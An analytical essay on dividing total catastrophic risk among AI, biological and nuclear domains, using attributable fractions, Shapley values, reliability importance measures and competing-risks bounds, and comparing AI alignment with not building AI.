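Epidemiologists face the same problem with diseases that have several causes. Their usual measure is the attributable fraction, for which Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, gives this formula:

attributable fraction = (risk in the whole population − risk among unexposed people) / risk in the whole population

If the exposure causes the disease and removing it would change nothing else, the attributable fraction is the proportion by which the total would fall without the exposure. Levine notes that the fractions for different causes usually add up to more than 100%, whereas in the three-domain example the falls from removing each domain add up to less than the total.

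The reason is that the causes combine differently. In the example, one catastrophe is enough, so when two happen, removing either leaves the other. Many cases of disease need two causes together, so removing either prevents the case, and the case counts toward both. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, cites phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that causes intellectual disability only in people who have a faulty gene and also eat phenylalanine, which is found in most protein. The disability is therefore 100% genetic and 100% environmental. The AI-assisted pandemic described earlier also counts toward both of its causes, which is why the "but for" rows added up to 6% when the total was 5%.

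Sums above 100% are common. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, quote fractions for deaths from oesophageal cancer worldwide: 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit, 18.6% for high body mass and 7.3% for chewing tobacco. These add up to 115.8%, before counting any other cause.

Lee and Wu solve this by giving combinations of causes their own shares. For deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan, they attribute 19.7% to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone, 27.1% to the two acting together and 34.7% to neither. Ending betel chewing would therefore prevent 18.5% + 27.1%, or 45.6%, of the deaths. If the joint share were split equally between smoking and betel, betel's share would be only 32%, and a health ministry might underestimate the benefit of ending chewing.

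Krieger thinks it is a mistake to make causes add up to 100%. One of her examples is Richard Doll and Richard Peto's 1981 table of the causes of cancer, whose best estimates added up to 97%. Peto's 1985 version had almost the same figures but gave the total as "200 or more", because one cancer can have several causes. Her objection is right for attributable fractions, which measure the share of cases that removing each cause would prevent. An analyst can still split joint cases by a stated convention, as long as nobody reads the resulting shares as the effect of removing a cause.

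### The Shapley value

One way to get shares that add up to the total is to start with no risks, add the domains one at a time, and credit each with the resulting increase. However, the shares depend on the order in which the domains are added. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* gives an example about chronic cough. Smoking accounts for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and workplace dust together account for 51.2%. Dust's share is therefore 10.0% if it is added second, but could be different if it is added first.

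In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging over every possible order:

Shapley value = average of (total after the domain joins − total before it joins)

The three domains can be ordered in six ways. The calculation for nuclear war uses the combined totals for AI and biological risk (10.36%), AI and nuclear war (9.6%), and biological risk and nuclear war (4.6%).

| Order | Total before nuclear joins | Total after | Increase in points |
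|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, AI, biological | 0% | 2% | 2.00 |
| Nuclear, biological, AI | 0% | 2% | 2.00 |
| AI, nuclear, biological | 8% | 9.6% | 1.60 |
| Biological, nuclear, AI | 2.8% | 4.6% | 1.80 |
| AI, biological, nuclear | 10.36% | 11.8% | 1.44 |
| Biological, AI, nuclear | 10.36% | 11.8% | 1.44 |
| *Average* | | | 1.71 |

When the total is the chance of at least one catastrophe, the Shapley value splits each future equally among the catastrophes in it. In a future with both an AI and a nuclear catastrophe, for example, whichever domain joins first gets the credit, and each joins first in half of the orders. Nuclear war gets all of the 144 futures where it is the only catastrophe, half of the 36 it shares with one other domain and of the 16 it shares with the other, and a third of the four with all three. Its share is 171.3 out of 10,000, or 1.71%.

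Without such a table of futures, the analyst needs a total for every combination of domains, which is seven totals for three domains and 511 for nine. For long lists, *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) suggests averaging over at least 1,000 randomly chosen orders.

*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) recommends the Shapley value because it is the only method that meets all four of the paper's conditions for a good division, one of which is that the shares add up to the total. But someone who would attribute a future entirely to the catastrophe that set off the others has no reason to accept an equal split. If a nuclear war caused a pandemic, the Shapley value would still attribute half of that future to the pandemic.

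The shares can also depend on how the table is divided into rows. If two catastrophes always happen together and each has a 10% chance, each gets 5 points. If an analyst splits one of them into two rows that also always coincide, each of the three rows gets 3.33 points. The split domain's share rises to 6.67 points, even though the underlying risks haven't changed.

### The catastrophe that strikes first

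A first-cause model gives each future to whichever catastrophe happens first. It uses hazard rates, where a domain's hazard rate is the chance per year that its catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. If the rates are steady,

share = total risk × domain's hazard rate / sum of all the hazard rates

Lee and Wu convert a probability into a rate with this formula:

rate = −ln(1 − probability) / length of the period

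They prefer rates because probabilities depend on how long a study lasts. Over a long enough period, smokers and non-smokers both have a 100% chance of dying, so comparing probabilities would attribute no deaths to smoking.

In the three-domain example, the rates depend on whether there is a war, so we calculate the shares separately for each case and then average them. This gives 7.60 points for AI, 2.49 for biological risk and 1.71 for nuclear war. These shares are almost the same as the Shapley values because, when rates are steady and two catastrophes would both happen, each is about equally likely to come first.

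The formula can mislead if the risks peak at different times. Suppose two independent domains each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, but one can do so only before 2050 and the other only after. The early domain's share is 10 percentage points and the late one's is 9, whereas steady rates would give each 9.5. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected most of the AI risk to come late in the century, so dividing their forecasts by first cause would give nuclear war a slightly larger share than the formula does. Counting only the first catastrophe makes sense for extinction, but less sense for events that kill a tenth of humanity.

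### Importance measures from reliability engineering

Engineers use importance measures to rank the parts of a plant by their effect on the chance of an accident. Three of these measures can be applied to domains.

| Measure | Formula | AI | Biological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | Change in the total / small change in the domain's probability | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Risk reduction worth | Total / total without the domain | 2.57 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
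| Fussell-Vesely | Domain's probability / total | 68% | 24% | 17% |

Birnbaum's measure shows how sensitive the total is to each domain's figure. Here, reducing the AI risk by one point, in the same proportion with and without a war, lowers the total by 0.9 points. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, recommend the measure for deciding which rough estimates deserve more research. They also mention its main weakness, that it ignores how likely the event is. An asteroid impact with an independent one-in-a-million chance would score 0.88, well above nuclear war.

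Risk reduction worth expresses, as a ratio, how much the total falls when a domain is removed. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) introduced it for choosing improvements. For deciding which existing safeguards to maintain, the paper defined risk achievement worth, which is the total if the event were certain divided by the actual total. Any one catastrophe would raise the total to 100%, so every domain scores 8.5 and this second measure can't rank them.

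The Fussell-Vesely measure has two definitions. Haugen and Rausand define it as the probability, given that the system has failed, that at least one sufficient set of causes containing the event has occurred. Here, a catastrophe in any one domain is sufficient, so the measure is the domain's probability divided by the total. But *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014) gives a formula that takes the drop in the total when the domain is removed and divides it by the original total. This formula would give AI 61% instead of 68%.

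The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the chairman of the NRC, calls the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary". It warns that a group of components can matter even when no single component does. The two catastrophes that a war always sets off together are an example, since preventing both would remove the whole risk.

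The committee also warns that an incomplete model distorts the measures. The three-domain example has no residual domain. Adding an independent residual of 5% would raise the total to 16.2%, and removing AI would then cut the total by 42% instead of 61%.

### Why war can't be a fourth slice

The AI, biological and nuclear shares already include all the catastrophes that war brings about, so listing war as a fourth share would count them twice. In the example, guaranteeing peace would reduce the total by 5.85 points. Adding 5.85 to the three shares gives 17.65 points, about one and a half times the total.

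An analyst could force the list to add up to the total by treating war as a fourth member in the Shapley calculation. War would get 3.08 points, AI 6.22, biological risk 1.69 and nuclear war 0.81. The nuclear share would fall by more than half only because the analyst had added war, its cause, to the list. War's share would be barely half of the amount by which total risk would fall if there were no war.

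Ferguson and colleagues explain a similar difficulty with strokes. Poor diet causes some strokes by raising blood pressure. Improving diets therefore prevents some of the strokes that treating blood pressure would have prevented, and leaves fewer people with high blood pressure to treat. Diet and blood pressure are at different points in the same chain of causes, as war and nuclear catastrophe are.

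A two-way table can show both the domains' shares and the driver's contribution without counting anything twice. The analyst calculates the domains' Shapley values once with the driver as it is and once with it absent, then subtracts the second set from the first.

| Percentage points | Remains without the driver | Due to the driver | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.98 | 2.62 | 7.59 |
| Biological | 0.98 | 1.52 | 2.49 |
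| Nuclear | 0 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| *Total* | 5.95 | 5.85 | 11.80 |

The rows and columns both add up, apart from rounding. In the table, AI has the largest share, and peace would remove about a third of it and all of the nuclear share.

Futures with a war account for 7.04 points of the total, but 1.19 of those points would remain if there were no war, so 5.85 are due to the war itself. If war is one of several drivers, each needs its own table, because their contributions can overlap.

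### A public summary, a budget and a lawsuit

The Shapley value is the best choice for a public summary because the shares add up to the total and the rule is easy to explain: if several catastrophes happen in the same future, each gets an equal share of it. In the example, AI gets 64%, biological risk 21% and nuclear war 15%. The summary should also give each domain's own probability, or readers may think the chance of an AI catastrophe is 7.6% when it is 8%.

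The domains also need clear definitions, because a broad definition can inflate a domain's share. Levine points out that counting "age over 15" as a risk factor for breast cancer would give it an attributable fraction of 100%. Similarly, "catastrophes involving AI" could include nearly every catastrophe as AI spreads, even if AI made none of them more likely.

A funder shouldn't divide money in proportion to any of these shares. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research*, criticises the idea that each disease should receive research money in proportion to the suffering it causes. The Global Burden of Disease study, a common source for such figures, assigns each death to exactly one disease, so the figures add up but don't count smoking or poverty as causes. Wang also worries that funders of research on lung cancer, oesophageal cancer and heart disease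 might each leave research on quitting smoking to the others. Work to prevent a great-power war could go unfunded in the same way if AI, biological and nuclear risks have separate budgets.

The fall on removal is a better starting point for funding decisions because it measures an effect on the total, but real projects rarely remove a whole risk. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* therefore also calculates the effect of realistic changes. In its simulated data, reducing physical inactivity by a fifth would prevent about 6.7% of strokes. In the three-domain example, cutting the AI risk by 5% would lower the total by 0.36 points, while halving the nuclear risk would lower it by 0.72. If projects to do each cost the same, the nuclear project is the better choice, even though AI's share is more than four times as large.

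AI's 64% share describes possible catastrophes, so it doesn't help decide who is liable for one that has already happened. A court needs to know how likely it is that this catastrophe would have happened without a particular party's contribution. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a worker with lung cancer who smoked and was exposed to asbestos. The risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, there is an 85% chance that the worker would have avoided the cancer without smoking and a 79% chance without asbestos.

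Those figures can help a court decide whether each exposure was a cause, but they add up to 164%, so it can't use them to divide the damages. Luo and colleagues' equal-split rule, which gives the same result as the Shapley value, assigns 52% to smoking, 46% to asbestos and 3% to other causes. A rule that puts more blame on the employer raises the asbestos share to 56–57%, and one that puts more on smoking lowers it to 35–36%. The medical data are the same under each rule, so the court has to choose a rule on legal grounds.

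Courts may also depart from the probabilities altogether. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), workplace asbestos had raised a worker's risk of mesothelioma, a cancer, by only about 18%, while a common legal test requires the risk to have at least doubled. Luo and colleagues report that the UK Supreme Court still assigned full responsibility to the workplace exposure because it had "materially increased the risk".

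## Working out what risk remains when one domain is removed

How much the total risk falls when one domain is removed depends on how large the other risks are and on the method used to make that domain safe. It also depends on what would have happened instead in the futures where that domain causes the first catastrophe.

### When another risk is much larger

Suppose humanity faces two independent risks of extinction, one of 1% and one of 99%. Its chance of surviving both is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.99%. Removing the smaller risk raises that chance only to 1%. If the larger risk didn't exist, removing the smaller one would raise the chance of survival from 99% to 100%, a gain 100 times as large. The gain is smaller in the first case because 99 out of every 100 futures saved from the smaller risk still end in extinction from the larger one.

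For independent risks, the general rule is

fall on removal = the domain's probability × the chance of escaping all the others

Ord discusses this arithmetic in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. One consequence is that large risks matter out of proportion to their size. For example, independent risks of 10% and 90% give a total of 91%. Removing the smaller risk lowers the total by 1 percentage point, to 90%, while removing the larger one lowers it by 81 points, to 10%. The reduction is 81 times as large, although the larger risk is only nine times as likely.

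Each removal also achieves more than the one before. With four independent risks of 50%, the chance of survival is 6.25%, and each removal doubles it. The first adds about 6 percentage points and the last adds 50. Positive dependence makes small risks matter even less. If the 10% catastrophe happens only in futures where the 90% one also happens, removing the 10% risk does not raise the chance of survival.

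These effects are slight when all the risks are small, as Ord also notes. If one risk is 10% and the other is 1%, removing the smaller one lowers the total by 0.9 percentage points instead of 1. In a forum discussion, Elga compares the effects of slightly raising each of two survival chances. If the chances are 90% and 99%, raising the lower one produces a 10% larger gain in overall survival than raising the higher one by the same amount. If they are 80% and 99%, the gain is about 24% larger. No individual risk in Ord's table exceeds 10%, so the adjustment is much smaller than the threefold uncertainty he attaches to each estimate.

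### Dividing a budget between independent risks

When survival chances are low, the adjustment can determine where money should go. In the earlier example from Elga and colleagues, raising one survival chance from 4% to 9% is better than raising another from 40% to 80%, because it multiplies the chance of surviving everything by 2.25 rather than 2.

They also work out the best way to divide a budget, assuming that each dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by a fixed amount. For each risk, the planner calculates

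current chance of survival / increase in that chance if the whole budget went to this risk

The money goes first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending on a risk raises its ratio, and once that ratio reaches the next lowest, the two risks share the money equally.

Suppose $100 million could raise the chance of surviving risk A from 20% to 60%, or the chance of surviving risk B from 40% to 80%. The ratio of the starting chance to the possible gain is 0.5 for A and 1 for B. The best plan is to spend $75 million on A and $25 million on B, which brings both chances to 50% and the chance of surviving both to 25%. An even split gives 40% × 60%, or 24%, and so does spending everything on A.

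The 783 people mentioned earlier were among 2,072 who completed such tasks in two experiments and passed an attention check. In both experiments, people rightly gave more money to the risks that money could reduce most, but too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to people's choices and to the best allocations. People gave about four-fifths of the ideal weight to what money could achieve, but only about a quarter of the ideal weight to the chance of survival.

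To make the task easier, the second experiment described each project by the chance of avoiding a disaster. One group also saw the number by which spending the whole budget would multiply that chance. Neither version improved the allocations, and 59% of the people who saw that number failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions.

Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk. This is good advice for anyone using a domain table, even when the risks are dependent, as long as someone calculates the overall risk correctly.

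The mistake probably does less harm in practice than in the experiments. The tasks used survival chances from 1% to 99%, and a commenter on Elga's forum post calculated that humanity had less than a 0.1% chance of surviving in the example shown. With risks of 10% or less, a planner can do nearly as well by funding the project that most reduces the risk it targets per dollar. Elga and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants weren't policymakers and that real projects usually achieve less with each additional dollar.

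### Background risk in later centuries

The other risks matter much more when the aim is to secure a long future. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) shows this with a 2017 model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagine spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1% of its current level. They assume that, without extinction, humanity would survive for a million years with a population of ten billion. Under one of their three estimates of the biological risk, the project costs $18–50 per year of life saved.

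Thorstad objects that the model ignores background risk, the danger from everything the project doesn't address. Humanity might escape the pandemic and then die out from something else. If b is the biological risk per century and r is the risk from all causes, and both stay constant, the expected number of life-years gained is

10¹² × 0.01b / (r × (r − 0.01b))

The 10¹² is the number of years that ten billion people live in a century. Since 0.01b is tiny, the gain is almost proportional to 1/r², so multiplying the risk by 20 divides the project's value by about 400.

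| Assumption | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| Original model | $18–50 |
| Total risk of 1% a century | $18–50 |
| Total risk of 20% a century | $7,100–20,000 |
| Total risk of 20%, with biological risk reduced only this century | $35,000–100,000 |

For comparison, Thorstad puts the cost of the best global health programmes at about $100 per life-year. He concludes that people who stress how much danger humanity faces may weaken their own case for reducing any one risk.

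In the forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord broadly agrees with that conclusion and points out that he made the same argument in *The Precipice*. But he thinks the assumption that risk stays high is more contentious than the assumption that humanity lasts a million years. The nautilus has existed for about 500 million years. If humanity had even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting that long, its expected future would exceed a million years.

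*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes a similar reply. Its example assumes a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state with almost no risk of extinction, and a 10% chance that nothing else would destroy it first. Background risk would then make preventing an extinction 100 times less valuable, but the value would still be enormous if the future could be large enough.

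These replies are right that a small chance of a safe future can dominate the average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century and a 10% chance that it stays at 1%. Averaging the life-years gained across the two cases lowers the cost from $7,100–20,000 to about $175–490, and the safer case provides 98% of the gain. Ord himself suggests a better criticism might be that so much of the expected value comes from unlikely, very long futures, where averages may be a poor guide.

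None of this has much effect on a table of risks up to 2100. If the other risks total 20%, removing an independent 1% risk lowers the total by 0.8 points instead of 1. The 400-fold difference comes almost entirely from later centuries.

### Blocking a catastrophe, a technology or a driver

So far, removal has meant making one catastrophe impossible while everything else stays the same. In practice, people have to use a particular method, which may affect other domains. For example, there are at least two very different ways to remove the risk of an AI catastrophe.

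The risk from AI could be removed in two ways. One is better alignment, meaning methods that make AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. People would still build and use the systems. The other is not to build them at all.

In the earlier example of 1,000 futures, 25 had an AI catastrophe without a pathogen, 15 had a pandemic without AI, and 10 had a pandemic engineered with an AI system's help. A first-cause rule counts 35 of these 50 futures under AI. If the first 25 all involve a loss of control over AI, perfect alignment would prevent them but not the other 10, in which the AI system did what a malicious user wanted. Not building the AI systems could prevent all 35. So an analyst who subtracts the whole AI row to estimate the risk that remains after perfect alignment gets 1.5% instead of the correct 2.5%.

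Not building AI would also remove whatever protection it offers. More capable AI can both increase and reduce the biological and nuclear risks, so those risks could go up or down without it.

The table below shows how much this matters in the three-domain example. The first row gives the original figures. The last two rows give the figures if AI systems had been either doubling or halving the chance of the other catastrophes, whether or not a great-power war occurred.

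| | Biological | Nuclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 2.8% | 2% | 11.8% |
| AI systems in use, but AI catastrophes impossible | 2.8% | 2% | 4.6% |
| No AI systems, which had doubled the other risks | 1.4% | 1% | 2.35% |
| No AI systems, which had halved the other risks | 5.6% | 4% | 8.8% |

The last three rows all remove the AI domain completely, but the remaining risk ranges from 2.35% to 8.8%. Not building AI reduces risk less than half as much as alignment does if AI mostly protects people from other dangers, but more than alignment does if AI mostly makes those dangers worse.

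*Contra Thorstad* suggests that very advanced AI might almost eliminate the possibility of human extinction for billions of years, which is the extreme form of the protective case. A commenter objected that this makes the argument for reducing existential risk depend on much stronger assumptions, including that one technology can remove the danger from all the others. If the suggestion is right, never building AI would prolong the other risks far beyond the period in the table.

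The remaining risk also depends on how people carry out either plan. A treaty against building advanced AI might improve cooperation between great powers, while a threat to bomb another country's data centres could start a war. Alignment may also change the other risks. If people trusted AI systems more, laboratories and armed forces would probably use them more.

Acting on a shared driver instead of removing a domain doesn't usually reduce any domain's risk to zero, but it can reduce several domains' risks at once. In the three-domain example, guaranteeing peace would leave a total risk of 5.95%, even though most of the AI risk would remain. Making both biological and nuclear catastrophes impossible would leave 8%.

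### Why a record of first causes isn't enough

Even if removing one domain leaves the others unchanged, we may not be able to calculate the remaining risk. Statisticians call this the problem of competing risks. *Competing Risks* (Lindqvist, 2006) traces it to 1760, when the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli tried to separate the risk of dying of smallpox from the risk of dying of other causes.

The usual approach is to assign each cause of death a latent time, which is when it would kill a person if nothing else did first. If a person would die of smallpox at 30 and of heart disease at 60, the record shows only the death from smallpox. The crude probability of death from heart disease by age 70 counts only the people who actually die of it by then. The net probability also counts those who would have died of it by then if nothing else had killed them.

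The difference is easy to calculate if the causes are independent, but often they aren't. In one of Lindqvist's examples, engineers replace a machine part when they notice signs of wear, so the parts they replace are often the ones about to fail. An analyst who assumes that replacement is unrelated to a part's condition will overestimate how reliable the parts are.

More data of the same kind can't solve the problem. According to the Cox-Tsiatis theorem, for any model in which the latent times depend on each other, there is another with independent latent times that predicts the same record of which cause occurred first and when. David Cox noticed this for two causes in 1959, and Anastasios Tsiatis proved it for any number in 1975.

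We can see why by building the independent model with an imagined record of a million civilisations like ours, each of which continues until its first catastrophe.

1. For each moment, find the rate at which AI strikes among the civilisations that have not yet had a catastrophe. Do the same for all other causes together.
2. Invent a model in which AI acting alone would strike at exactly its recorded rate, the other causes acting alone would strike at theirs, and the two are independent.
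3. Calculate the chance of escaping both up to any date. Because the two are independent, it is the chance of escaping AI multiplied by the chance of escaping the others.

That product equals the recorded proportion of civilisations still free of catastrophe, because the two rates add up to the total rate at every moment. The invented model therefore matches every date and cause in the record, whatever process produced the record.

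Every AI catastrophe might really have come one day before a nuclear war that was going to happen anyway, in which case removing AI would save almost nobody. In the invented model, where the causes are independent, it would save most of the civilisations AI had destroyed. No statistical test on the record could distinguish these two cases, so the independent model's good fit isn't evidence that the causes are independent.

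The theorem applies most directly to extinction, because no other catastrophe can happen to humanity afterwards. After a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, another can still happen, so a long enough record would contain some information about dependence between domains. But the first catastrophe may have made the second more or less likely, and the record still wouldn't show what would have happened without the first.

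A forecast can give perfectly accurate crude probabilities, with a date for every risk, and still not show what risk would remain if one domain were safe.

### Peterson's bounds

The record does limit the answer. Suppose the total risk is one in six, as in Ord's table, and AI strikes first in 10% of futures. Other causes then strike first in 6.7%, and no catastrophe happens in the remaining 83.3%. If AI catastrophes became impossible and nothing else changed, each group of futures would be affected differently:

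- In the 6.7% where another cause strikes first, that catastrophe would still happen.
- In the 83.3% with no catastrophe, there would still be none, because no other cause was going to strike during the period.
- In the 10% where AI strikes first, another catastrophe might or might not have happened later in the period. The record doesn't show which.

The remaining risk is therefore at least 6.7%, if nothing else would have struck in the third group, and at most 16.7%, if something else always would have. These are Peterson's bounds:

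crude probability of the other causes ≤ net probability of the other causes ≤ total risk

If the other risks stay the same, removing AI lowers the total by between 0 and 10 percentage points. The reduction therefore can't exceed AI's crude probability.

Independence gives a single figure if the hazard rates of AI and the other causes keep the same ratio throughout the period, a condition known as proportional hazards. The other causes account for 40% of the total hazard, so the remaining risk is

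1 − (5/6)^0.4 = 7.0%

Without that condition, the remaining risk depends on when the other causes could strike. If they could strike only before AI could, the remaining risk would be 6.7%. If they could strike only afterwards, their 6.7% would all fall within the 90% of futures without an AI catastrophe, so their net probability would be 6.7 / 90, or 7.4%.

| Chance that another cause would have struck later in the AI-first futures | Risk remaining without AI |
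|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7% |
| 3.7% (independent, proportional hazards) | 7.0% |
| 25% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 11.7% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

Assuming independence gives an answer very close to the best case. Lindqvist describes a more precise result by Tim Bedford and Isaac Meilijson. If the recorded rates are constant, and the rate of the other causes would also be constant without AI, independence gives the lowest remaining risk that fits the record. At the start of the period, no AI catastrophe has yet hidden a later catastrophe from another cause, so the rate of the other causes can't be lower than their recorded rate. If their rate is constant, it can't be lower at any later time either. Under these assumptions, the remaining risk ranges from 7.0% to just under 16.7%.

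The outer limits are the same whether Ord's 10% for AI is a crude or a net probability. If it is net, the risk from the other domains is still between 6.7% and 16.7%, and only the figure for independence changes, to 7.4%. Ord's rows for the other domains combine to about 8.7% if they are independent, which is within the range. It is slightly higher than the other figures, mostly because the published numbers are rounded.

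### Information that narrows the range

The most useful extra information is the chance that another catastrophe would have happened anyway in the futures where an AI catastrophe comes first. Forecasters can estimate this directly if asked, for example, "Suppose an AI catastrophe was going to happen before 2100, but a technical fix prevented it. What is the chance that another catastrophe would happen by 2100 anyway?" For someone who answers 30%, the total risk without AI would be 6.7% + 0.3 × 10%, or 9.7%. Like other counterfactual forecasts, this answer can't be checked against an outcome.

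Knowing the causal structure can also give an exact answer. In the three-domain example, the total risk is 11.8%, and an AI catastrophe comes first in 7.6% of futures. Peterson's bounds for the risk without AI are therefore 4.2% and 11.8%, and assuming independence gives about 4.4%. If we also know that war is the only shared cause and how large each risk is with and without war, we can calculate the remaining risk in each case and average the two, which gives 4.6%.

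Even the strong shared driver in that example raises the remaining risk only slightly above the figure for independence. The upper bound is much higher because it requires that another catastrophe would have happened anyway in every AI-first future. The remaining risk could be near the upper bound, but only for a specific reason, such as a war that nearly always causes both kinds of catastrophe.

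Statisticians can sometimes estimate the remaining risk using covariates, which are recorded characteristics that affect the risks. Suppose machines can fail from corrosion or vibration, and some of them operate in air so dry that they almost never corrode. Their failures show how often machines would fail from vibration if corrosion didn't exist. *Heckman and Honoré (1989)*, a set of notes on an article by the economists James Heckman and Bo Honoré, explains when this works even if the risks are dependent. Broadly, the characteristics must multiply each cause's hazard rate by some factor, and those factors must vary separately over a very wide range, including values close to zero. The dependence between the risks must also stay the same as the characteristics change.

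This method needs many cases, and there is only one human civilisation. Forecasts for different scenarios are a rough substitute. In the slow-progress scenario of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median AI risk was 2%, and the answers implied a non-AI risk of about 5%. That would be a fair estimate of the risk without AI only if slow progress didn't come with other changes, such as a weaker economy or less rivalry between great powers.

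An intervention provides better evidence than a naturally occurring difference. If doctors give a random half of a population a vaccine that prevents only one disease, the deaths in that half show the risk from everything else. Nobody can run such a trial on global catastrophes, but smaller trials can still help test individual links between domains, for example by showing whether faster vaccine production stops outbreaks that an AI system helped to cause.

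Lindqvist also describes work by Ming Zheng and John Klein showing that an analyst who already knows the copula can calculate the net probabilities from the record. The copula is a function that describes how the latent times depend on each other, separately from how likely each cause is to occur. Partial knowledge of it narrows the bounds. For global catastrophes, though, forecasters would have to estimate the copula by judgement, and most would find that much harder than estimating the chance that another catastrophe would have followed.

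### When the bounds stop working

Peterson's bounds assume that removing AI catastrophes leaves every other latent time unchanged. This is a reasonable approximation for a technical fix that affects only AI catastrophes, but not for a decision against building AI, which could change what happens in all three groups of futures.

Suppose an AI-designed vaccine was the only thing that stopped a catastrophic pandemic in one in twenty of the futures with no catastrophe. Without AI, those futures would add 4.2 points to the total. The remaining risk would be between 10.8% and 20.8%, and the top of that range is above the original total. Not building AI could therefore make a catastrophe more likely, even though it prevents every AI catastrophe.

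The lower bound can also be wrong. Suppose a third of the catastrophes in the 6.7% of futures where another cause strikes first are pandemics that needed an AI system's help, which the table's attribution rule counts as biological. Removing AI would prevent those pandemics, and if nothing else replaced them or struck in the AI-first futures, the remaining risk would be 4.4%.

The net probability for "everything except AI" therefore depends on how we assume AI catastrophes become impossible. Researchers can ask forecasters for this probability under two assumptions. The first is that from tomorrow AI systems never escape their operators' control and nobody can use them to cause a catastrophe, but people otherwise use them as before. The second is that nobody builds systems more capable than today's. The difference between a forecaster's two answers shows how much that person expects more capable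 AI to raise or lower the risk from everything else.
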